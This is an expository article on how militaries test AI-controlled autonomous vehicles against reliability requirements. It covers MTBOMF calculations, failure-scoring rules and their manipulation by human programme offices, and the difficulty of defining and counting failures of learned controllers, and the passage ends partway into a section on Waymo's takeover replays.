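# Testing whether AI-controlled autonomous systems meet reliability requirements before deployment

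## Reliability requirements and how autonomous systems are tested against them

Reliability is the probability that a system will perform a stated function, for a stated time, under stated conditions. Armed forces set a minimum reliability for much of the equipment they buy. Before a new boat, aircraft or vehicle enters service, testers run it for many hours and count how often it fails. Engineers developed these methods for machines that failed mostly because parts broke or because the code had mistakes that a programmer could find and correct. Many newer vehicles carry no crew, and software trained on data controls some of them. The older methods can be trusted for such software only if their assumptions still hold, and some of those assumptions are part of the definition of reliability.

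### What a reliability claim has to contain

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Enclosure (4) to COMDTINST 4105.7* defines reliability using four elements: probability, satisfactory performance, time and specified operating conditions. A reliability figure is meaningless without all four. If a builder advertises a survey boat as 90% reliable, the builder also needs to state whether that figure applies to an hour or a month of operation, and to a sheltered bay or the North Atlantic in January. The builder also needs to define satisfactory performance, including whether a survey counts if the boat finished it only because a remote operator steered it off a sandbar.

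Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a valid reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. Military testers care most about mission failures, which stop a system from completing its mission, and they use written scoring rules to decide which test events qualify. The evidence is a record of those failures and of the exposure, which is the number of hours, miles or missions over which they occurred. The exposure is needed because ten failures would be a good record over 10,000 hours but a very poor one over 20. Published accounts of AI incidents usually omit it, so Pan and colleagues use them only to classify causes, not to compute failure rates.

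Operating conditions should be specified as an operational profile, which sets out the tasks and conditions a system will meet in use and the share of each. The Pentagon's version is the Operational Mode Summary/Mission Profile, and guidance in the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* calls for tests that push a system at least to the limits of that profile. A system's failure rate can depend heavily on the shares. Suppose a boat has one mission failure per 200 hours in open water and one per 10 hours in a crowded harbour. If it spends 90% of its time in open water and the rest in the harbour, its failure rate is 0.9/200 + 0.1/10 = 0.0145 per hour, or one failure about every 69 hours. If the harbour share rises to 30%, the same boat fails about every 30 hours, with no change to its hardware or software. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council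 panel's study of Pentagon practice, concludes that no system has a single true mean time between failures, before or after it enters service.

### From hours between failures to mission success

For a machine that runs continuously and can be repaired, the usual measure of reliability is the mean time between operational mission failures (MTBOMF). Testers add up the operating hours of all the vehicles in the test and divide by the number of mission failures. If three boats run for a total of 600 hours and have eight mission failures, their MTBOMF is 75 hours. An average based on only eight failures is uncertain, so testers may also report a lower confidence bound, which is the lowest MTBOMF consistent with the data at a stated confidence level. For a missile or other single-use system, the corresponding measure is the share of trials that succeed.

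It is tempting to read 75 hours as the time a boat will run before it fails. The usual calculation gives a less comfortable answer. It assumes a constant failure rate: a boat that has run for fifty hours is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just left the pier. The rate is then 1/MTBOMF per hour, and the chance of getting through any short interval is one minus the rate times the length of the interval. Multiplying those chances together over a mission of m hours gives the probability of finishing without a mission failure:

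R(m) = exp(−m / MTBOMF)

With a mean time between operational mission failures (MTBOMF) of 75 hours, a system completes a 24-hour mission successfully with probability exp(−24/75), about 73%. With an MTBOMF of 25 hours, the probability is exp(−24/25), about 38%. Even a system with an MTBOMF of 75 hours has only a 37% chance of running for the full 75 hours without a failure. Raising the success rate on the 24-hour mission to 90% requires an MTBOMF of about 228 hours, roughly three times the original 75.

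The 75-hour figure is the minimum that a December 2013 Department of Defense acquisition report gives for the Remote Multi-Mission Vehicle, an uncrewed craft that the U.S. Navy wanted for hunting mines with a towed sonar. In fiscal year 2015, the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which assesses weapons independently of the services that buy them, estimated 22.7 hours for the vehicle and 18.3 for the whole minehunting system. At a constant failure rate, the vehicle would have about a 35% chance of running for 24 hours without failing, and the whole system about 27%.

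The conversion between MTBOMF and mission success rate is only as accurate as the assumption of a constant failure rate. A craft with one part that reliably wears out at around 75 hours would also have an MTBOMF of 75 hours, but it would finish nearly every 24-hour mission if the crew replaced the part in time. Another craft might fail often in its first hours at sea but run for weeks if it survives them. Its mean could also be 75 hours, with a mission success rate well under 73%. The National Research Council panel accepted the exponential formula as a reasonable default because it keeps the statistics simple and the results easy to compare with a requirement, but the panel found no scientific basis for ruling out other failure patterns. Under most other patterns, the mean alone does not determine the chance of mission success.

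### Availability, safety and accuracy

Reliability concerns how long a system works before it fails. The U.S. Army definition, for instance, allows only planned maintenance during that time. Operational availability is the long-run proportion of time a system can perform its mission, so it also depends on how quickly people can get parts and repair the system. In a simple case, it equals the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the average time out of action. A vehicle that runs for an average of 75 hours between failures and then spends an average of 25 hours awaiting and undergoing repair is available 75% of the time.

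Reliability and availability can differ widely. A controller that crashes every five hours on average and restarts in five minutes is available more than 98% of the time, but if each crash ends the mission, it will complete fewer than one 24-hour mission in a hundred. The Navy's operational testers worry about the opposite case, a reliable system that is rarely available. In OPTEVFOR's *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022), they make availability central to their assessment because a weapon that always hits its target is of little use if it is rarely ready to fire.

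Safety is distinct from reliability and availability, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) lists each of them among the properties that make a system suitable for field use. An uncrewed boat that stops whenever its sensors disagree may be very safe but too unreliable to finish its patrols. A boat that passes dangerously close to fishing vessels can still complete every patrol, and its record of mission success will not show the danger until it hits one.

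Developers of AI components often quote accuracy, which should be kept separate from reliability. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications a model makes over a particular dataset. This measure doesn't account for operating time or the mission. For example, a boat's obstacle detector that processes ten camera frames a second and classifies 99.9% of them correctly makes about 36 errors an hour. If the errors are isolated frames, the tracking software may smooth them over with no effect on the boat. If they all occur in a row, over about three and a half seconds, as a buoy appears out of the glare, the boat may hit the buoy. Accuracy is the same in both cases. Pan and colleagues therefore treat average benchmark scores as a measure of capability, and want reliability to be judged by how the whole system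 behaves across repeated demands.

### Who sets the requirement, who tests and who decides

In U.S. military programmes, officials set the reliability requirement well before any testing. Under a 2024 instruction, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which advises the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, validated needs that the services share. The Pentagon replaced that validation process with a Joint Forces Requirement Process on 15 January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The U.S. Navy (2023) says its reliability engineers check that a requirement is physically realistic and help turn it into contract terms.

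The National Research Council panel wanted every reliability requirement to be relevant to the mission, technically feasible, measurable and testable, and wanted contracts to require compliance. This is harder for autonomous systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or untestable. For example, a tester cannot count failures against a requirement to "navigate safely in traffic".

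There are two kinds of testing. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still changing the design, so that they can find faults, fix them, and check the fixes. Operational testing takes place under realistic conditions, with ordinary military users and maintainers, on a system that represents what the factory will produce. Under the 2024 Department of Defense instruction, each service has an independent operational test agency that plans and runs these operational tests and reports directly to the head of the service. Contractor employees may take part only to the extent that they would support the system in real operations. For programmes on the test director's oversight list, the director approves the test plan before testing and afterwards sends an independent report to the Pentagon's leadership and to Congress. For AI components, the operational testers also hold back a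 set of test cases that the developers never see.

Measured reliability can depend on how a system is tested. Contractor tests of the minehunting vehicle, completed in fiscal year 2013, suggested that its reliability had improved. DOT&E objected that the tests had not been operationally realistic and that newer developmental data cast doubt on whether the improvement was sufficient. A test with expert handlers on a quiet range samples a different operational profile from the one in the requirement, and that difference alone can double the apparent MTBOMF, as the harbour example shows.

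A separate official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether to buy or field the system, weighing the test reports alongside cost, schedule and military need. Major programmes must complete initial operational testing to inform the decision on full-rate production. Autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention, also go through two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding.

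Systems that fail their reliability tests can still go into production. The National Research Council panel reported that half of the 52 major systems on which the test director reported to Congress between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, and that all 52 went on to full-rate production. The panel attributed part of the problem to who bears the risk. A commercial manufacturer pays for an unreliable product through warranty claims and lost sales. In defence, the government has often committed to large purchases before the deficiencies appear, and the troops have to use the unreliable equipment.

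### Autonomy, AI and learned controllers

In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense distinguishes autonomy from AI, two terms people often use interchangeably. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one means of carrying out the task. The guidebook's example is a driverless ground vehicle. A vision component trained on data interprets the camera images, a route planner may follow elaborate hand-written rules, and another component combines their outputs to decide on braking and steering. The vehicle could be fully autonomous with no trained components. It might also be autonomous only part of the time, pulling over at roadworks and calling a remote operator to drive it through.

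For reliability testing, the important difference between controllers is where their decision rules come from. A programmer specifies what a hand-written controller should do in each situation, so an investigator can in principle trace a bad decision to the rule behind it. A learned controller is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, and its rules exist only as a large set of numerical parameters. The 2024 Department of Defense manual, the Pentagon's main manual for operational testing of AI, notes that the same data can produce different models on different training runs. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers. It does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, as when developers train a vehicle's steering in simulation.

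Most of the statistics assume that the system does not change during testing. A controller meets that condition if its developers freeze its parameters after training, but each update produces a new version that needs its own test record. A controller that keeps learning in use may change its behaviour during testing. The manual therefore requires test plans to state when and how often developers train the models, and whether training continues during the test.

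### Which assumptions are at stake

Standard Pentagon analysis, as the National Research Council panel describes it, assumes that a repair leaves the system as good as new, that every vehicle in the test has the same distribution of times to failure, and that this distribution is exponential. These assumptions were already approximate for engines and pumps, and a learned controller raises different problems. Restarting it after a failure restores the same software with the same weakness. Ten boats running identical copies may well share a distribution of times to failure, but their failures may not be independent. If all ten meet the same fog bank, they may all fail in it, and the ten failures then provide little more information than one.

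Failures in software are random for a different reason than failures in hardware. A bearing can survive one trip and fail on an identical trip the next day. Software faults, as the National Academies volume explains in its chapter on growth models, repeat identically whenever the same operation calls on the same code, so their apparent randomness comes from the pattern of use. A frozen learned controller is similar, although its cameras will almost never deliver exactly the same image twice. Its mean time between operational mission failures (MTBOMF) therefore largely measures how often it encounters situations it handles badly. If the operational profile is wrong, more test hours under that profile will not correct the estimate.

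Testing raises reliability because it leads to repair, in which engineers find the cause of a failure, change the design and confirm that the change removed the fault without introducing new ones. A programmer can often confine a correction to a few lines of code, but engineers usually correct a learned controller by retraining it, which can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the failure, including some it used to handle well. Pan and colleagues think the established methods can still work if engineers reinterpret repair and exposure for AI and treat old evidence as no longer valid once the model changes. Anyone who has to certify an autonomous system against a reliability requirement now faces the question of how much of each method still applies after that reinterpretation, from scoring a single failure to approving an updated controller.

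## How test teams count mission failures

The three boats in the earlier example had eight mission failures in 600 hours, for an MTBOMF of 75 hours. The hours come mostly from hour meters, but a committee determines the number of failures. The test crew might write up forty incidents over those 600 hours, from a blown fuse to a boat adrift, and the committee has to decide which of them stopped a mission and whether the boat was at fault. Engineers call this failure scoring.

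### From incident to count

Before the test, officials write the failure definition and scoring criteria, a document that sets out which functions the system must perform, how much degradation is tolerable, and how to sort incidents. Under *MIL-S-62469(AT)*, a military specification for a semitrailer used with Patriot air-defence missiles, the trailer fails if it cannot perform its specified functions on the move or during emplacement. Failure is harder to define for a survey boat. If its sonar could drop out for twenty minutes of a 24-hour survey, officials have to decide in advance whether that survey would still count, perhaps by allowing gaps of up to ten minutes.

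The Department of the Army's *Army Acquisition Procedures* (2018) treats these criteria as one of three parts of a reliability requirement, alongside the number and the operational profile. Changing any of the three changes the requirement and needs approval. This is sensible because raising the sonar allowance from ten minutes to thirty would excuse the twenty-minute gap and increase the MTBOMF without any change to the boat. The Army also advises against scoring partial failures, such as half a failure when a boat completes half its survey.

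When something goes wrong, the test crew fill in an incident report. The U.S. Army Developmental Test Command's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 1-1-030 RAM-D and ILS Analysis* (2008) lists what it should contain: the operating time on the vehicle and on the failing component, the component's serial number, the conditions, the effect on the vehicle, how the crew detected the fault, and how they repaired it. Weeks later, this report may be the scorers' only information about the event. If the entry is just "engine stopped", they can't tell whether a pump broke or an operator let the fuel run out. The form is also better suited to broken parts than to wrong decisions by working software, where there is no failed component to identify.

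The scorers then classify each incident. In one Army scheme, every mission failure also counts as an essential maintenance action, and every essential maintenance action also counts as an unscheduled maintenance action. In the Test Command's sample table, two vehicles had a combined 28 unscheduled maintenance actions for hardware, of which 10 were essential and one was a mission failure. A claim about the number of "failures" could refer to any of these three counts.

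Some incidents belong in none of these classes because the test itself caused them. If a faulty transmitter on the range jams a boat's control link, scorers can rule the event a "no test". They should then remove the affected hours as well as the failure. Such rulings can also easily be used to discard unfavorable results, so the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Reliability and Maintainability (R&M) Engineering Management Body of Knowledge* (2025) tells government reviewers to check contractors' "no-test" decisions and other exclusions.

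In a separate decision, which the Army calls chargeability, scorers assign each incident a primary cause. They may charge it to the contractor's hardware or software, to the operators or maintainers, or to the manuals, training or supply of parts. An incident's class does not determine its cause, since an operator's mistake and a broken shaft can both end a mission.

Scorers might classify the three boats' forty incidents as four no tests, 26 lesser failures and ten mission failures. If they attribute two of the mission failures to the remote operators and exclude those two, eight remain, which is the number used to calculate the 75-hour figure.

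### Who scores, and what they gain

The Army's scoring meeting has four principal members, each with one vote. The materiel developer runs the programme and buys the equipment, the combat developer speaks for the soldiers who will use it, the training developer prepares their instruction, and an independent evaluator judges the results. The tester, who saw the events, attends only as an adviser. The chair sends out the incident reports at least two weeks ahead, and a majority decides each score. If there is no majority, the evaluator decides, and the minutes record any dissent.

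A low failure count helps the programme office, which has a schedule and a budget to defend. The users' representative has reason to be strict about equipment that soldiers will depend on, but may also want it badly enough to be lenient. The training developer has reason to prefer that incidents be attributed to hardware, because operator error can look like a failure of training. The evaluator has to defend the reliability estimate later and has the least to gain from an inflated one. Members may resist these pressures, but the other three can outvote the evaluator, so it matters that the Army lets anyone present a different estimate, as long as they also show the agreed one and explain the difference.

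Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code limits contractors' involvement in operational testing. The Army also bars the contractor, which may have the most money at stake, from any meeting that scores data for an operational reliability estimate. Army officials may still question the contractor's engineers, who know the design best, but they must do so separately and keep a written record.

### Choices that move the result

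Suppose that three of the eight mission failures happened because the navigation computer froze, each time on a separate mission. An engineer has one fault to fix, but the navy lost three missions, and MTBOMF measures lost missions. Counting the freezes as one failure would leave six failures and raise the MTBOMF to 100 hours. Merging is fair if the computer froze three times in one morning before the operator gave up and brought the boat home, because only one mission ended. It is also fair if a dead power supply disables the radio and the sonar, producing three reports of a single failure. PPI's *Failure Analysis and Corrective Action Report* includes a reporting form with a field for such cases, where engineers mark a failure as independent or dependent.

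It is harder to decide whether to count operator errors. Adding back the two missions lost to operators gives ten failures and an MTBOMF of 60 hours. Army developmental testers usually report such errors for information but leave them out of the comparison with the requirement, because they are assessing the equipment. In the Test Command's sample table, the two vehicles have one mission failure charged to hardware and another charged to maintenance personnel, so including the second would halve the mean time between failures. Leaving out human errors makes sense for judging whether a contractor delivered what it promised, but it is a poor way to predict performance in service, where people will make the same mistakes. A mistake that several trained operators make may also point to a badly designed control panel.

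A programme office can also change whether a failure is attributed to design or handling after it has been recorded. *F-35 Program Massages Flight Test Results*, a Defense-Aerospace trade-press account of findings by the Pentagon's test director, reports that the F-35 fighter programme office did this in mid-2013 with broken nut plates, the threaded anchors that hold access panels in place. The office reclassified all of them from design failures to "induced" damage, which implied that technicians had mishandled them. The reported flight hours between design-related failures rose at once, with no change to the aircraft. *Not Ready for Prime Time*, by the watchdog group POGO, draws on the same account and adds that the time between inherent failures was one of the measures in Lockheed's contract. Programme analysts also told maintainers to merge repeated discrepancies into single entries.

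Testers also have to choose which hours to count. Suppose the boats spent another 300 hours at anchor with their electronics on and their engines off. Adding that time gives 900 hours and an MTBOMF of 112.5. This could be legitimate if the operational profile includes waiting at anchor, but then failures at anchor have to count too. According to Defense-Aerospace, the F-35 analysts instead counted the flight hours of aircraft with older components but excluded those components' new failures.

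Hours may be the wrong unit. The Army's test procedure also allows miles, rounds fired or operating cycles. Suppose the 600 hours consisted of fifty 12-hour missions, and six of the eight failures happened during launch. Twenty-five 24-hour missions would also take 600 hours but involve half as many launches, so there would be about three launch failures. The total would fall to about five, and the MTBOMF would rise to about 120 hours. Failures per launch would be a useful second figure for a boat like that.

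Programme offices understandably want to strike out failures they have already fixed. Suppose two of the eight were leaks from a hull seal in the first 400 hours, after which engineers fitted a new seal and there were no leaks in the last 200. Striking out both leaks leaves six failures, or a mean of 100 hours between failures. But 200 hours without a leak is, on its own, weak evidence that the new seal is better. At the old rate of one leak per 200 hours, a seal that was no better would still have a chance of exp(−1), about 37%, of running that long without leaking.

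The Department of the Army requires three things before a failure can be removed from the count: a complete analysis of its cause, a test that demonstrates the fix, and confirmation that future units will have the fix. The fix also must not create new ways to fail. If it makes a failure rarer but doesn't eliminate it, scorers apply the failure rate after the fix to the whole test. For example, a pump that failed four times in the 300 hours before a fix and once in the 300 hours after it would count as two failures over the 600 hours instead of five.

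The same boats and the same log can therefore give very different results:

| Treatment | Mission failures | Hours | MTBOMF (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting count | 8 | 600 | 75 |
| Three computer freezes merged into one | 6 | 600 | 100 |
| Two operator errors included | 10 | 600 | 60 |
| Standby hours included | 8 | 900 | 112.5 |
| Two seal leaks struck out | 6 | 600 | 100 |
| Freezes merged, leaks struck out, standby included | 4 | 900 | 225 |

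At a constant failure rate, an MTBOMF of 60 hours implies a 67% chance of completing a 24-hour mission, and one of 225 hours implies 90%. Testers can move from one figure to the other without falsifying any records, by changing which incidents they count as mission failures, so counts can end in dispute, as the count for the Navy's minehunting vehicle did. The best protection is to agree before the test on how incidents will be counted and to publish the excluded incidents along with the total.

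### Failures that nobody notices

Test teams can count only the failures they notice. The Navy's Unmanned Influence Sweep System is a semi-autonomous boat that clears mines by generating the magnetic fields and sounds that set them off. In November 2019, Navy personnel operated it from a shore site in Florida for an operational assessment. The acoustic generator suffered a mission failure that nobody discovered until after the assessment, according to *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)*, an entry in DOT&E's fiscal year 2020 report. A boat with this kind of failure can still follow its planned track without setting off acoustic mines.

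An unnoticed failure makes both the failure count and the operating hours wrong. If a generator stops 20 hours into a 60-hour test and nobody notices, the testers will record no failures in 60 hours. The correct entry is one failure in 20 hours, because the generator could not fail again while it was stopped. However the failures were counted, the boat in the Florida assessment ran for too short a time to show whether it would meet its reliability requirement. The Navy still used preliminary results from the assessment to inform its January 2020 decision to begin low-rate production.

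DOT&E recommended fitting a sensor to monitor the generator's output, so that operators would be more likely to recognise a failure. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering says engineers often overlook software failures in which the software does not detect that a sensor, communication link or other hardware has failed. It wants specifications to require an appropriate response to every critical failure of this kind. Detection matters more on an uncrewed boat because nobody is aboard to hear that the generator has stopped.

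People can also hide failures, often without meaning to. An operator who restarts a frozen computer and carries on may not think the event worth reporting. SaRS's *Data Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action*, a chapter of a British defence manual, recommends an easy-to-use reporting system and a no-blame culture, so that people record any abnormality. Test support can hide failures too. In the Florida assessment, the sweep boat's cameras and radar did not show remote operators enough to routinely avoid other vessels without help from the safety boats alongside. A collision that a safety crew prevents will not appear in the count unless someone records the crew's help.

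### From failure report to repair

Engineers also use the incident report to get the fault fixed. They enter each failure in a reporting and corrective-action system, which they call a closed loop because they close an entry only when a retest shows that the repair has worked. In its 2025 guidance, the Pentagon asks contractors to record every failure from subsystem tests onwards and to require the same of their subcontractors. Government and contractor staff then meet regularly as a failure review board to judge whether each diagnosis is thorough enough. The contractor's engineers are not allowed to help score an operational test, but they can take part in these meetings, where the job is to explain the failure.

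The repair list should also include problems that the test team did not charge as mission failures. The two operator errors left out of the boats' score may still justify a new control panel. The three computer freezes count as three mission failures but go on the list as one repair, which is a strong candidate to be done first.

Technicians can't always find the cause of a failure. They may remove a suspect unit, test it on a bench and find that it works. In its 2015 study, the National Research Council panel quotes one group of engineers who estimated that 30–70% of electronic components blamed for failures later test as good. If three of the eight mission failures ended this way and someone deleted them, the MTBOMF would rise to 120 hours, even though those three missions had still ended early. The panel recommended that contractors hand over all their reliability test data, including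 failures for which they found no cause. For software-heavy systems, it also wanted every failure report, including when the failure occurred and when the developers resolved it.

The panel wanted the Pentagon, before it invited bids, to state how its tests would define failures and to have outside experts review the plan. Bidders would then include in their proposals the failure definitions and scoring criteria for checking compliance with the contract. Nobody knows at that stage which incidents will occur, so it is harder to write a definition that excludes an embarrassing one.

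Scoring rules ordinarily count both hardware and software failures towards the system total, according to the National Academies volume. But different processes produce the two kinds of failure, and the panel suggested that estimating each rate separately before combining them may work better. If the three freezes were software failures and the other five were hardware failures, the boats had one software failure per 200 hours and one hardware failure per 120. The two rates still add up to one failure per 75 hours, but the engineers can now see how much each contributes.

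The panel also recommended collecting failure data after systems enter service and building a database of the reliability that programmes reach at each stage of development. The database would hold separate records for major subsystems, especially software, and officials could use it to compare a new programme's progress with that of earlier ones. The panel acknowledged that some of its recommendations overlapped with existing rules, but said it had included them to encourage more conscientious implementation.

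## Defining and counting failures of a learned controller

The scorers of the three boats' log could disagree about whether to merge three computer freezes, but nobody doubted that a frozen computer had malfunctioned. With a learned controller, scorers can disagree about whether there was a malfunction at all. Suppose a survey boat's controller swings wide around a moored barge, loses forty minutes and misses the end of its survey. One scorer may call this a navigation failure and another good seamanship. The log contains the boat's track, speed and sensor data, but these aren't enough to determine which scorer is right.

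### Vague requirements

In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense uses a robot arm to show how hard it is to write a testable requirement for behaviour. The arm has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else in its workspace. If engineers require the arm to grasp the tool and not touch any objects, the rules conflict, because the tool is an object. If they list the objects to avoid, someone will eventually leave an unlisted object, such as a mug, on the bench. If they delete everything they can't test, only a general statement of purpose remains, and the designer and the scorers have to guess what it means in practice.

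The department attributes part of the problem to unstated assumptions. A trained coxswain knows without being told that it is fine to cut across an empty anchorage but not one full of swimmers. The requirement for a learned controller has to specify the available actions and when each is correct, but its writers can't foresee every circumstance the boat will meet.

### No reference answer

In software testing, an "oracle" is a means of deciding whether an output is correct. For a payroll program, it might be a sum calculated by hand. The lack of dependable oracles is the main obstacle to testing autonomous systems, according to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025). Human experts sometimes disagree about the right manoeuvre in an unfamiliar situation.

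A situation may also have several right answers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which concerns software agents built on language models, describes correctness as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that repeated runs can give different but equally acceptable results. A boat that meets a ferry could slow down or turn to starboard, and an experienced mariner might accept either.

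If scorers accept every defensible action, though, a pass may mean little. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call this false acceptance in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. In their example, a car approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it through without adjusting its driving. It passes even if it would also have driven through a red light. They also describe false rejection, in which a test requires something physically impossible. If another car cuts in too late for braking to help, the crash reveals nothing about the controller.

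*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) describes a way to screen out such cases. Testers rerun the simulation from one reaction time before the failure, using a modified version of the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path. They keep the failure only if the modified planner avoids it. Because the rewind is short, testers can discard failures that the planner could have avoided by acting earlier. For example, a boat may be unable to avoid a collision in the last second because it entered the channel too fast a minute before.

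### Failure without a fault

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board wrote in its preliminary report that all aspects of the self-driving system had been operating normally, with no fault messages. Fortune (2018) reported that the sensors detected her about six seconds before impact and that the software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. The software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking, but the automatic braking was disabled. According to the findings quoted by the broadcaster KQED, the design relied on the human operator to step in but did not alert them.

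The event was plainly a failure, but scorers would have no failed component to charge it to.

While the crash was still under investigation, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues used it in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018) to show how a decision can go wrong. The system might have mistaken the pedestrian for a plastic bag, an error of perception. It might have recognised her but wrongly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, an error of reasoning. Or it might have got both right and still chosen the wrong action. Training data can also cause errors. A classifier trained on house cats and tigers may not recognise a cougar, even if its code has no bugs.

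A system can also fail while doing what its designers intended. Radar on a moving Tesla produced many false alarms for stationary objects, so the designers had the autopilot ignore such objects and left the driver to watch for obstacles. In two incidents, a Tesla on autopilot hit a stationary fire truck at 60 mph. Making the system more sensitive would cause more needless and possibly dangerous stops.

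Sparrow and colleagues therefore want testers to find out whether engineers can fix a shortfall outright, can reduce it only by making something else worse, or must accept it. The answer matters for repair and chargeability, but a mission failure should still be counted, because the mission ended early in every case. Finding the answer usually requires recordings of what the software perceived and predicted, not just mission results.

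### Harmless errors and hidden outcomes

A wrong decision may do no harm. If a boat's camera software fails to detect a kayak, the boat may still pass fifty metres away by luck, and the log will record a successful mission. The test team can find the error only by comparing the software's detections with what was there. A team that reviews every hour of video will therefore find more wrong decisions than one that reads mission reports, even with the same boat.

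Once a safety operator takes control, nobody can observe what the controller would have done next. A Tesla user interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened."

Nervous operators take over more often than relaxed ones, so the number of takeovers depends partly on the operator. The count also misses dangerous behaviour that nobody interrupts. Pan and colleagues make this point about the takeover reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars.

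### One log under four rules

Suppose a boat with a learned controller runs for 300 hours under a safety operator, against the same 75-hour requirement as before. Its log contains 20 events. Two missions ended early. The operator took over 13 times, and replays in simulation indicate that four of those missions would otherwise have ended early. The other nine takeovers were precautionary. Reviewers also found five wrong decisions that did no harm. The result depends on how many of these classes the scorers count:

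| Events counted as failures | Failures | Hours per failure | Meets 75 hours? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Aborted missions | 2 | 150 | Yes |
| Also takeovers that replay shows would have ended the mission | 6 | 50 | No |
| Also precautionary takeovers | 15 | 20 | No |
| Also harmless wrong decisions | 20 | 15 | No |

Counting only the two aborted missions makes sense if the boat will always have an operator as attentive as the one in the test, because the other four missions finished. If the boat will operate without such supervision, six is the better count. Assuming a constant failure rate, an MTBOMF of 150 hours gives about an 85% chance of completing a 24-hour mission, and an MTBOMF of 50 hours gives about 62%. The figures in the last two rows shouldn't be converted this way, since they include events that would not have ended a mission.

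The boat could have four failures in 300 hours and still average 75 hours between them. Whether it passes for unsupervised use therefore depends heavily on the replays. It meets the requirement if two of the four serious takeovers would in fact have ended harmlessly. If the replays wrongly cleared three of the nine precautionary takeovers, the boat has nine failures and an MTBOMF of 33 hours.

The hours also need checking, because the controller isn't under test while the operator is steering. If the operator steered for 30 of the 300 hours, the six failures occurred in 270 hours of exposure, and the MTBOMF falls from 50 hours to 45.

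### Fixed rules and risk limits

One remedy is to write the scoring rules as code, so that every test is scored the same way. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) presents such a framework for simulated driving tests, which produce too many results to review by hand.

Some of their rules are prescriptive, meaning the car must always obey them. For instance, when all other road users behave reasonably, the car must not collide with anyone or break traffic rules. If the car violates a prescriptive rule even once in any test, the whole system fails.

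Fixed rules work badly when other people behave unreasonably. Most people would accept a car crossing a solid white line to avoid a child, and would rather it briefly followed the car ahead too closely than hit something. For these situations, Myers and Saigol use risk-based rules, which give each outcome a severity level instead of a pass or fail. One scale they suggest runs from S0, for cosmetic damage, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. A regulator then sets a maximum rate for each level.

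The limit for one type of situation is the tolerable rate divided by how often the situation arises. If a regulator tolerates one serious collision with a crossing ferry per 100,000 hours, and a boat meets a crossing ferry every 10 hours, then at most one crossing in 10,000 may end in a serious collision. Measuring a probability that small takes a great many simulated crossings. Each limit covers outcomes of the stated severity or worse. If a limit on thin safety margins didn't also count crashes, a vehicle about to fail it could improve its score by crashing.

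For the 300-hour log, a navy could set one limit for mission-ending events and another for all events at least as serious as a precautionary takeover. If the limits were one per 75 hours and one per 20 hours, the boat's six mission-ending events would exceed the first limit, and its 15 events in the broader category would just meet the second. Using both limits is more informative than choosing one row of the table, and it keeps a long list of minor events from hiding a few serious ones.

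Myers and Saigol leave the hardest choices to others, such as when a car has enough room to overtake a cyclist and what level of risk a regulator should accept. Their system makes those choices easier to revise, because testers can apply new rules to old logs without repeating the tests, provided the logs contain the necessary data. Severity levels give no weight to a wrong decision that caused no harm, unless it reduced a measured safety margin.

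### Human performance as a standard

Armed forces already have standards for the people who do these jobs, and the Department of Defense suggests using them as a baseline for autonomous systems. For example, a boat's controller might have to match the scores of qualified coxswains on the same course. The department warns that suitable human standards may not exist and that some need expert interpretation. A coxswain's examination also doesn't test whether the candidate can tell a floating log from a swimmer, because nearly everyone can, so a controller could pass it without that ability.

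Someone also has to choose which human driver to use as the reference. Regulations may call for a "careful and competent" driver, but drivers differ in skill. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) warns that a less skilled driver would be a poor reference in a critical situation, while an overcautious one would make the vehicle less useful. Myers and Saigol considered a reference algorithm that every vehicle would have to match, but decided against it because the regulator would have to build and verify its own driving system, and requiring vehicles to do at least as well in every scenario could force developers to copy that system.

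A recent test shows why the purpose of the comparison matters. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), an autonomous vehicle failed eight of 14 tests of driving competence. It mostly drove cautiously in the tests it passed. For example, when another car was about to cut in, its behaviour was conservative or ultra-conservative in 81.5% of cases. Such caution is acceptable in a safety test, but a boat this cautious may not finish its survey on time.

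The Department of Defense also describes certifying a system task by task, much as people gain qualifications in stages. A navy could approve the boat for open-water surveys but not for harbours. The scorers would then need a definition of failure only for the approved tasks, although the department expects some subjectivity to remain in tasks that involve complex decisions.

### Replaying takeovers

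*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo has used simulation to estimate what its cars would have done without a takeover. Engineers load the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from the moment of takeover, run the same software version that was driving, and let the simulated car continue for a few seconds. They then check whether its path overlaps the recorded path of another road user.

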